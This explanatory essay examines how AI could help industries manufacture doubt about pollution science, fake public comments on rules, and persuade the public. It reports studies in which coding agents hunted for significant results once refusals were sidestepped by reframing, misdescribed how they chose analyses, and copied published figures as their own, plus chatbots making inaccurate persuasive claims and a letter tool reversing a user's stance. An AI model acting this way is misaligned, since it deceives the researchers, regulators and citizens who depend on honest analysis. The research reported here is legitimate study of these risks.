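*An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox, 2023) describes an early version of the assistant, a script that leads ChatGPT through a review in small steps. Cox used small steps because chatbots at the time lost track of long documents and tended to give vague advice. The script is a series of fill-in-the-blank templates. With one template, the model receives a paper's abstract, lists every claim that an exposure causes a disease, and arranges the claims in a table. The script saves each answer and supplies it, or a summary of it, to later templates. The model reviews the study's design before its data analysis and leaves the abstract until last, when it can compare the abstract's claims with the faults it has already listed.

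Cox asked ChatGPT to assess a study of 68.5 million Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The study had found that cutting fine-particle pollution by 10 micrograms per cubic metre would lower the risk of death by 6 to 7%, and that a stricter US standard would save about 143,000 lives in a decade. ChatGPT first called this "strong evidence" of cause and effect. Its answers became much more critical when Cox gave it separate sections of the paper and asked how to improve each one, including its treatment of causality. The final review advised the researchers to "propose a more measured policy recommendation".

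Most of the entries in that review name a *potential* bias, such as errors in estimating how much pollution people breathed. These are fair questions, but they apply to almost any non-experimental study of pollution, and the review doesn't estimate whether any of the biases is large enough to matter. It also recommends "propensity score matching", a way of comparing similar people with different exposures, although the study had already used methods of that kind. An author could deal with such a list in an afternoon, but a regulator who received one for every study in a risk assessment would need experts to work out which points were serious.

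Critics told the Guardian that the tool could automate the industry's old tactic of sowing doubt. Chris Frey, an engineering dean at North Carolina State University, said that science denial contains valid points but is often based on "overemphasis or omission". In emails to industry researchers, which an advocacy group obtained through public-records requests, Cox described the project as removing "propaganda" from epidemiology and doing "critical thinking at scale". Cox had also let the American Petroleum Institute "copy edit" some earlier findings, but replied that the edit "amounted to suggesting a small change" and noted having received public research funding as well. The newspaper later changed the article's headline, which had referred to a "plan" to amplify doubts, to *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025), which makes a weaker claim about Cox's intentions.

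The emails suggest that Cox sincerely thinks much of epidemiology is unsound. His tool could still serve a campaign, since tobacco companies often paid sincere critics. The choice of papers to run through it matters more. The tool would presumably list just as many potential biases in the chemical industry's own studies. Other researchers have used the technology to check for industry influence. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) applied a language model to studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer, looking for the authors' ties to companies.

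### What happens when the question is hostile

Cox's first answer differed from the later ones because the questions were different. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured how much a question can change a model's conclusions. They wrote four summaries of invented study results. One showed a real effect, one showed an apparent effect that another factor explained, one came from a study large enough to show that there was no effect worth mentioning, and one came from a study too small to show whether there was an effect. They gave a language model each summary with each of four instructions, repeating every combination 30 times. A second model then compared the 480 answers with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the conclusions were wrong.

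| Study results | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to find only flaws | Told to find any positive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The 97% figure is the closest these experiments come to manufactured doubt. The hostile instruction didn't ask the model to say anything false. The model didn't change the numbers, but it found reasons to distrust them that a tobacco lawyer could also have used, such as the sample size or suspiciously similar results across different tasks.

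The 100% figure is stranger. When told to look for positive signs in the study that was too small to be conclusive, the model usually declined to claim an effect, but then called the result a credible finding of *no* effect. That mistake would suit a manufacturer well, because it presents a study too weak to detect harm as evidence of safety. Critics made a similar complaint about the Bureau of Mines' animal tests of leaded petrol.

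Each row of percentages comes from 30 answers about a single summary, so it measures how consistently the model treats that summary, not how it would treat 30 different studies. A model instructed to ignore a study's strengths can also hardly give a balanced verdict, but a sponsor could publish the criticism without the instruction.

### Will an AI analyst search for the wanted result?

A sponsor can get more from an AI agent that analyses data itself. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can write and run statistical programs, so either could carry out a specification search in minutes. In February 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether two such agents would do it, using data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents refused direct requests for significant findings on the grounds that this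 would be scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as legitimate work, both agents tried many analyses and reported inflated estimates. The estimates were most inflated where the original study's design left the most choices open.

Newer agents may not need such persuasion. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. An analyst who chose one test in advance and used the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance would report a false finding about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the worst of the four agents 98%.

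A few analyses are enough to produce rates like these. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effects, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agents often tried to correct for the number of tests, but the corrections didn't work because the agents had used the data to decide which tests to count.

Gunsilius and colleagues also tested agents on real data by resetting and rerunning them on different parts of the same dataset. On data from a famous minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. Some agents selected their results while claiming that they hadn't, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of how it chose its analysis.

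Those requests were for a strong result, but a sponsor wants a particular one. Two experiments tested requests for a particular result, using the same international survey data that teams of human researchers had earlier used to study whether immigration reduces support for welfare. The experiments' findings seem to conflict.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three sets of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduced support for welfare changed some of their methods but barely changed their average estimates. When the agents were told to favour results that supported this hypothesis, Claude Code reported that it was supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with two under neutral instructions, while Codex rose only from three to five.

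Claude Code's estimates hardly changed under the biased instructions. Under neutral instructions, it often stated beforehand what would count as support, such as negative and significant results on at least four of six questions, and half of its conclusions quoted such a rule. Under the biased instructions, only two of 20 did. Without a rule, it could describe much the same numbers as a success. A reader would have had to check the estimates to notice this.

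The second experiment produced analyses that are harder to fault. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including immigration and whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then picked one of the 100 to report. There were 20 agents for each belief, 160 in total.

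When AI agents with opposite beliefs studied how immigration affects attitudes to welfare, they reported opposite effects. The gap between their results was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held those beliefs. A smaller gap remained even after the data were scrambled to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents chose what to try next. When a simple analysis suggested that immigration reduced support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent, given almost the same result, adjusted for differences between countries that might be distorting it. A careful statistician might do either. The bias came from investigating only the inconvenient result, and then from choosing which of the 100 analyses to report.

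Reviewers mostly couldn't detect the slant. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Panels of three people with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the analyses and passed 31 (78%) by majority. The panelists often disagreed, so a pass is not strong proof of quality. But they had about as much detail as a reader of a typical published paper gets, and analyses from opposing sides passed at similar rates.

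The two experiments probably got different results mainly because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, while Miao and colleagues looked mostly at the one result that each agent chose to report. Miao and colleagues also compared opposite beliefs with each other, rather than one belief with no belief, and made every agent do ten rounds, which gave the bias time to grow. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code stopped after about 53 analyses on average and Codex after 18. The model versions differed too. The reported result is the better measure for judging a sponsor, because a sponsor publishes the analysis it likes, not the average of everything it tried.

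Each analysis in the second experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. One tobacco consultant charged $225 for an hour's work against Glantz's paper, and that sum would pay for more than 130 such analyses, even without allowing for inflation. A sponsor could order 20 for less than $34 and keep the most useful.

Agents also make it easier to re-analyse other people's studies, as the beryllium industry did. The first step is getting the original researchers' programs to run, which can be slow, skilled work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 results from 54 papers. Claude Code reproduced 93% of the results without help, and Codex reproduced 62%.

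Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or programs were missing, and both agents recognised this every time when they didn't have the published paper. When they had it, they sometimes copied its figures and presented them as their own. Codex still answered 90% of the impossible tasks correctly with the paper alone, but only 60% when the instructions also encouraged it to match the published findings. Claude Code's score had already fallen to 63% with the paper alone and was 70% with the instructions, so the instructions can't explain its errors. The errors favoured the published result, which is the opposite of what an industry attacking a study would want, but they suggest that an agent is an unreliable check on a sponsor's own paper.

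### Would the models refuse?

*PseudoBench* (2026), a test from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, asked seven AI research agents to support 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as the invention of a perpetual motion machine. Each agent had to plan the research, carry it out and write a complete paper. The agents hardly ever refused, and their average times ranged from three and a half to 14 minutes per paper.

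The best agent scored 27.4% for "resistance". A second model scored each paper for quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness, and resistance is 100 minus the average of those scores. An agent could therefore raise its resistance score by writing a worse paper, so the 27.4% doesn't mean that the best agent refused about a quarter of the requests.

The researchers also chose absurd claims, excluding anything that scientists might reasonably debate. An industry's claims are usually plausible, like the suggestion that some non-smoking wives in the Japanese study secretly smoked. Agents would presumably be even less likely to refuse such claims. *PseudoBench* offers some support for this, since the agents kept more closely to false claims that looked like physics or engineering than to claims about mystical energy. But a language model did the main scoring for persuasiveness, so the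 scores are weak evidence of whether a toxicologist would believe the papers.

Models respond differently to requests for outright fraud. A separate test gave 13 models requests ranging from innocent curiosity to deliberate fraud. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* reports that xAI's Grok supplied a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* that "guard rails are easily circumvented".

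A sponsor may never need to circumvent a model's safeguards. Most of what the tobacco companies bought was legal and, taken individually, respectable, such as a critical review, a re-analysis, or a letter about a study's weaknesses. Honest scientists routinely ask for the same things, so a model that refused such requests would be of little use for research. The dishonesty usually lay in how the sponsor chose and presented the results, which need not be mentioned in any prompt.

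### What is already reaching journals

AI agents already write entire research papers in large numbers. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an analysis of 651 manuscripts that agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote without human guidance, each estimating a programme's effect from real data. Researchers also use agents in their ordinary work. In an early 2026 survey cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists said they used coding agents regularly.

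The best evidence from published journals concerns a US government health survey, the same series that recorded the fall in blood lead in the 1970s. Its data are free and easy to download. Tulsi Suchak, Spick and colleagues reported in 2025 that papers linking a single factor in the survey to a single disease rose from an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Many didn't correct for the number of other links a researcher could have tested. When Suchak and colleagues made this correction in 28 papers on depression, only 13 findings were still significant. They suspected that AI was helping to produce the papers but couldn't show it for any particular one.

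Letters to editors have changed in a similar way. In 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour received a polished letter that criticised a new study and misdescribed papers he had helped to write. He and his colleagues then examined letters to medical journals and found that people who had suddenly begun publishing them in large numbers were about 3% of letter writers between 2023 and 2025 but wrote about 22% of the letters. The timing again suggests, but does not prove, that they used AI.

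Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless papers, were growing before chatbots existed. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the mills' output was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. AI removes one of the mills' main costs.

None of this shows that companies are ordering such papers. The researchers more likely want publications for their careers. The papers could still be useful to a company, because selective sharing works best with a large supply of small, independent studies. The survey measures lead and many industrial chemicals in people's blood and urine. A manufacturer could wait for somebody to publish a reassuring result and then publicise it, with no payment to the researcher to conceal.

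### What a sponsor still has to find

By the scarce-input test, AI should expand the tactics that a shortage of expert labour used to limit. It can now supply much of the labour for critiques, re-analyses and long technical responses, but it doesn't supply the credentials that help get them read. Cox's tool gets attention partly because Cox has a long career in risk analysis and a record of publications. An anonymous user could generate the same review but might struggle to get anyone at an agency to read it.

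A recent dispute over formaldehyde shows how much a sponsor can gain from access to regulators and from having its allies appointed. e-mc2.gr's *Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules* describes a 2023 paper that the American Chemistry Council funded and a scientist named Conolly wrote. The council also emailed the EPA after a meeting that February to argue that air with 0.3 parts per million of formaldehyde was safe. In 2025 some of the industry figures who had led the attack on the EPA's rules took over at the agency and began to dismantle those rules. Conolly, who had also worked for the military and in academia, called it "a cop-out" to dismiss research because industry had paid for it. AI could have helped write the paper, but the meeting and the appointments mattered at least as much.

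AI is also limited by the need for new data. An agent can analyse a survey a thousand ways, but someone still has to draw the blood or run the animal experiment. Easier analysis would not have ended Kehoe's control over lead research, because there was little independent data to analyse until Patterson and Needleman made their own measurements. AI probably matters most for hazards that scientists have already studied heavily and whose data are public, such as air pollution. If only the maker of a new chemical has tested it, the maker controls the evidence with or without AI.

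Peer review is a weaker barrier than it used to be, at least in lesser journals, since hundreds of the formulaic survey papers passed it. One reason may be that reviewers have relied on visible effort. A paper that repeats its main analysis in dozens of ways looks reliable partly because the repetition used to take days. dyb, in *editorial screening when science is cheap*, puts the speedup from coding agents at 172 times and argues that such repetition therefore no longer shows effort by the author. If so, editors and officials may fall back on an author's reputation. Respected scientists would then become more valuable to a sponsor, which could spend on them what it had saved on analysis.

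Technical comments on a proposed rule don't have to pass peer review, but the agency must answer every significant criticism, whoever signs it. Tobacco companies had to pay people to write their long submissions on plain packaging, and checking all of those submissions would have taken an experienced researcher many months. AI has cut the cost of writing to almost nothing. Unless officials can use it to check claims just as cheaply, the gap between the cost of writing submissions and the cost of checking them will grow.

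## Can AI fake public opposition to a rule?

Officials who work on a rule receive letters from citizens, and a campaign can make the rule look unpopular by faking these letters. Tobacco companies arranged such letters through mailing lists, newspaper advertisements and groups like the American Smokers Alliance. By 2017, five years before ChatGPT, US broadband companies were paying contractors who produced millions of fake comments.

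### Twenty-two million comments

That year the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal drew a record of more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The Republic's *NY AG*, an Associated Press story on that report, says an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. The aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

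The companies also paid for half a million letters to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*. They hired "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, and these firms submitted comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* notes that the attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of this.

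The other side had fake support too. About 9.3 million comments used false identities, and one college student who favoured the rules sent more than seven million of them. If one student could nearly match an industry's output, it already took little money to produce comments in bulk. The companies paid for the names of real people, which are harder to dismiss than invented ones.

The comments on both sides were repetitive. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law-review article based partly on interviews with agency staff, reports that only about 6% of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. Anyone who sorted the comments by wording or time could see that something was wrong. A language model can now word every comment differently, and the sender can space them out.

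The fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal, because the FCC had proposed it before they arrived.

### A vote in Southern California

The best-known case since then involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 or $100 for each gas appliance sold within the share the targets allowed, and $250 or $500 for each one above it. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 early deaths.

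Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace them to CiviClick, a Washington software company, in a story that also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public-affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

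The district's staff noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had drafted, and that several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

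Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply in alarm, or to delete the question as spam. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company story. But the Sierra Club had supported the rules, and the story doesn't explain how the campaigner chose whom to call. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes some legislators demanding an investigation. The denials are a good reason for one, but they don't show that most of the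 emails were false.

Klink gives a different account in Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview. Klink says the campaign needed "real emails from real voters", and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company approached more than half a million people. At one email each, about 4% of them would have had to respond, which is believable if the company picked people who were likely to agree. Some people may also have sent more than one email. The district amended the rules halfway through, so the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails in the second round. Klink also says CiviClick had guaranteed its results. Such a guarantee gives a company a reason to be careless about consent, but it isn't evidence that CiviClick was.

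It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick advertises itself as an "AI-powered" platform, but the *Los Angeles Times* said it didn't know how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that clients can use it to personalise messages. In the sponsored interview, he had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and individual storytelling. That sounds like the AI feature, but people can personalise messages without AI. The district never concluded that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

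The board rejected the rules seven to five. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, since most items attract only a handful of comments. Evan George of the University of California, Los Angeles, watched the hearing online. He recalled in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

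But the board faced pressure from many sources. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and Southern California Gas belonged to a coalition that had lobbied city officials. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that groups allied with the gas industry had sued the district over its authority to make such rules. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue as well. More than 200 people spoke at the hearing, for and against. *Assemblymember Davies Rallies Opposition to Natural Gas Rules*, from the state legislator's own office, openly describes an earlier event that handed out codes people could scan to send a letter of opposition.

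Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members also gave their own reasons. They worried about costs to property owners and manufacturers, and about whether the electric grid could cope. Those are reasonable concerns about a rule that would affect 10 million appliances.

Several groups claimed credit for the rules' defeat. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but this was in an article advertising CiviClick and may be exaggerated. Clevinger said the campaign "won by one vote", although two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. The Apartment Association of Greater Los Angeles, a landlords' group, told its members in *FOR NOW....Gas Appliances Saved by SCAQMD* that the result was "all because of you". The emails may have changed two votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

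### Other campaigns in 2025 and 2026

A similar dispute took place around San Francisco, where the Bay Area Air District had adopted a rule in 2023 to phase out gas water heaters. Board members received emails asking for studies of the economic effects of the district's rules, though the district already does such studies. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, on behalf of the Common Sense Coalition. The Bay Area Council, a business association, backs the coalition. The emails were private, so supporters of the rule couldn't see or answer the arguments until a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request.

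The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026). The article is a Sierra Club press release, but the newspaper did the checking. Ten of 85 is 12%, and the true share could be higher, so this is better evidence of false names than the five replies in Los Angeles, though it doesn't show that AI wrote the emails.

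Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found lobbying records showing that Chevron paid the Bay Area Council roughly $150,000. Neither organization has explained what the payment was for. Chevron, an oil company with a refinery in the area, was already a member of the council. It made the payment between April and June 2026, after the 85 emails became public in March, so the money probably did not pay for them. It could have paid for later lobbying against the rule, or for something unrelated.

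In November 2026 the board delayed the rule by a year, to January 2028, and exempted some homeowners, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances*. The district said it wanted to address costs and installation problems. Its staff had been presenting possible exemptions and other changes since April 2025, so the delay has a good explanation that doesn't involve the emails.

A campaign through CiviClick failed in North Carolina, where the pipeline company Williams wanted the Forsyth County commissioners to support an expansion of its Transco gas pipeline. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that the commissioners received 1,000 to 1,500 nearly identical messages that summer. When two commissioners wrote back, constituents said they hadn't sent anything. The board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, told a Williams employee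 that these people "didn't know who Transco was".

Williams insisted that local residents had chosen to take part. Its employee told the commissioners, more vaguely, that people had opted in "on a holistic basis" to messages about energy. If so, some senders may once have agreed to support gas in general and then forgotten. That would be less serious than forgery, but the commissioners still couldn't treat the emails as opinions about this pipeline. They voted unanimously to ask federal officials to deny the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. One commissioner, Dan Besse, said the sloppy emails made him wonder about the company's maintenance.

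Reports from elsewhere suggest these cases are not isolated. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes comments against renewable energy submitted under the names of people who hadn't authorised them or didn't exist, and says regulators had done little about it. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and environmental rules had attracted large numbers of comments, many written with automation or AI.

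The clearest evidence that AI wrote a misleading letter comes from a campaign about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had sued with 11 other states to block the deal. The group's website asked visitors to describe a time when they had lost a job or struggled for money, then drafted a letter for them.

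Rachel Antell, who finds and checks archive footage for documentaries and opposes the merger, tested the website by typing 14 words thanking Bonta for trying to block the merger. The software produced a letter under her name that urged Bonta to "drop your opposition" and described an invented memory of struggling to find work. *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (Antell, 2026) includes screenshots of the result.

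This was one test by an opponent, and Antell could read the draft before deciding whether to send it. The test doesn't show how many people sent letters they disagreed with. The software company's founder, who also co-founded the group, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and won't name the campaign's funders. The group denies that Paramount funds it directly, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

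The tool would have solved the problem that exposed Williams in North Carolina. Each letter would have had its own wording and a personal story, and a real person would have sent it. If an official had called, the sender would have said the letter was genuine, even if they had only skimmed it and the story was invented.

### Why numbers sway some officials

US federal agencies don't treat public comments as votes. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that the law generally doesn't require or even allow agencies to follow public opinion. A million copies of "I oppose this rule" should therefore carry little more weight than one. But a single engineer who points out that a part the rule requires doesn't exist can force the agency to change the rule or explain why it won't.

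For this reason, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded in 2022 that such comments were not a crisis for regulation. "Malattributed" comments are submitted under the name of someone who didn't send them. The article found no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules, though it predates ChatGPT. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that regulators also say substance matters most, and that research on who actually influences agencies has produced conflicting results.

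A sponsor may still want large numbers of comments, because officials who already favour its position can point to them as public support. This is presumably what the broadband campaign meant by "cover". The campaign also sent letters to members of Congress, who are free to act on public opinion.

Local boards are often more like Congress than a federal agency. Many members of the South Coast board are also county supervisors, mayors or city councillors. They face elections, so it's reasonable for them to care what voters think. They also see so few comments on most items that a few hundred can look like widespread opposition.

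Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, thinks officials have relied on the effort of writing a letter as a sign of public concern. Someone who spends an evening writing to an air-quality board probably cares about the subject. If AI reduces that effort to almost nothing, Cabaldon asks, how can an official know "what really matters to the public anymore?" Printed postcards and form letters had already reduced the effort, but officials could see that those were easy to send, whereas a personal letter written by a language model looks as if it took someone an evening.

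A board can also misread genuine letters. Suppose 20,000 different people did write to the South Coast district. They would be about 0.1% of its residents, and CiviClick had chosen whom to approach. The company uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. The board would hear from the people who agreed to write but not from those who ignored the request or would have supported the rule. This is selective sharing applied to opinions instead of studies.

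Groups that support such rules also solicit letters. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* asks readers to write to the Bay Area board in favour of the rules. Neither side's letters can show what most residents want. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would be more informative than 20,000 solicited emails, since its margin of error would be about three percentage points.

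Researchers can test whether officials recognise AI-written letters by comparing how often they reply to those and to letters written by people. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators on subjects such as gun control and health care. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered the AI-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points.

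That experiment is dated because it used GPT-3. Current models write far better, so the gap would probably be smaller today, but no one seems to have published a similar test with a newer model. A reply is also weak evidence of influence. Offices answer many letters that don't change anyone's vote, and the North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem with their emails by replying to them.

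### When every letter is different

Federal agencies have handled mass comments with software that groups similar texts, so that staff can read one copy and count the rest. The simplest versions of this software would fail if every letter were different. If 20,000 emails come from five templates, an official needs to read only five, but if each email is different and takes ten minutes, reading them all takes more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of one person's working time. Brookings warns that flooding an agency with varied comments could appeal to anyone who wants to "gum up the works", much as Philip Morris used volume against the EPA.

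Limits on automated submissions help less than one might expect. In 2023, the website that most federal agencies use to collect comments let organisations submit up to 500 comments an hour through its automated channel. At that rate, one organisation could submit 720,000 in a 60-day comment period.

Even if all 20,000 letters are worded differently, most would probably make the same few points about cost and the electric grid, and the agency has to answer each point only once. It can use a language model to group the letters by argument. The agency's extra work depends on how many new points a campaign can raise. Opponents of a rule usually run out of good points fairly soon, but AI can keep producing bad ones, and someone has to read each of those to find out that it's bad.

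Invented facts in fake comments are a bigger danger than the number of comments. Suppose a homeowner writes that installing a heat pump would require $10,000 of rewiring. An agency should give this more weight than a bare statement of opposition, because it is evidence of the rule's cost. If 500 such letters described different houses, none of which existed, the agency might overestimate the cost or add an exemption that few people need. Brookings notes that agency staff usually try to verify such information, and that courts can correct some mistakes. But checking a claim about one house takes a phone call or a visit, much longer than the seconds a language model needs to invent it.

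An agency must answer a technical argument no matter who signs it, so a campaign doesn't need fake citizens to make one. False names are most useful for making it look as if many people care and for claiming experiences that only an ordinary person would have. A campaign aimed at a federal agency would therefore get more from AI-written technical criticism, while one aimed at an elected board would get more from AI-written comments from invented neighbours.

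AI can also help real people comment on proposals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that organisations with lawyers and experts dominate the comment process, and that AI could explain a proposal to laypeople and help them frame their concerns in terms the agency must address. In Britain, according to Planning Magazine, an AI service already helps residents object to housing projects. The objections are the residents' own, though it is debatable whether the service improves planning.

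This makes a ban on AI-written comments hard to defend. Cabaldon has proposed a California law under which AI systems would not count as "persons" or members of the public, so agencies could ignore what they submit. The law would apply most clearly to software that comments on its own behalf, but all the campaigns described here put a human name on each message. Federal law likewise requires only that a person submit the comment, regardless of who or what drafted it.

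Agencies that can't tell real letters from fake ones could instead start to discount them all, though the law doesn't let them ignore letters entirely. Brookings compares this to an insurer that charges everyone more because it can't tell careful customers from reckless ones. Companies would lose little, because they can still send lobbyists and experts in person. Residents who have only their letters would lose much more, including those who oppose a company's position.

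## Can AI change what the public, journalists and officials believe?

Letters only give officials an impression of what people think. The cigarette and oil companies also tried to change people's actual beliefs through advertisements, press interviews and experts who seemed independent, but nobody measured the effect well. A chatbot's effect is easier to measure because researchers can choose at random who talks to it.

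### Why chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards that side than people who had no such conversation.

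In one study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and about two-fifths of its effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from conversation over a single generic message, so the advantage may depend on the model and its instructions. Both studies found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little, less than half a point in the larger study.

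Of the instructions Hackenburg and colleagues gave models, telling them to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Models given that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

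The extra claims were often wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it had to concentrate on facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since ordering a model to invent information didn't make it more convincing. Making more claims did, and a model that has to keep making them presumably starts to run out of true ones.

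A company could avoid that problem by supplying the facts itself. Tobacco companies had hundreds of genuine studies that suited them, more than any nine-minute conversation could use. Requiring chatbots to be accurate would not stop this, because selective sharing works with true findings. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told them to use only accurate information, but conspiracy theories are mostly false.

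A campaign wouldn't need an AI company's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Chatbots against professionals

Philip Morris and Exxon could afford the best human persuaders, so a chatbot would give such companies something new only if it were better or much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, again on British political issues. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could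 win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 13 |

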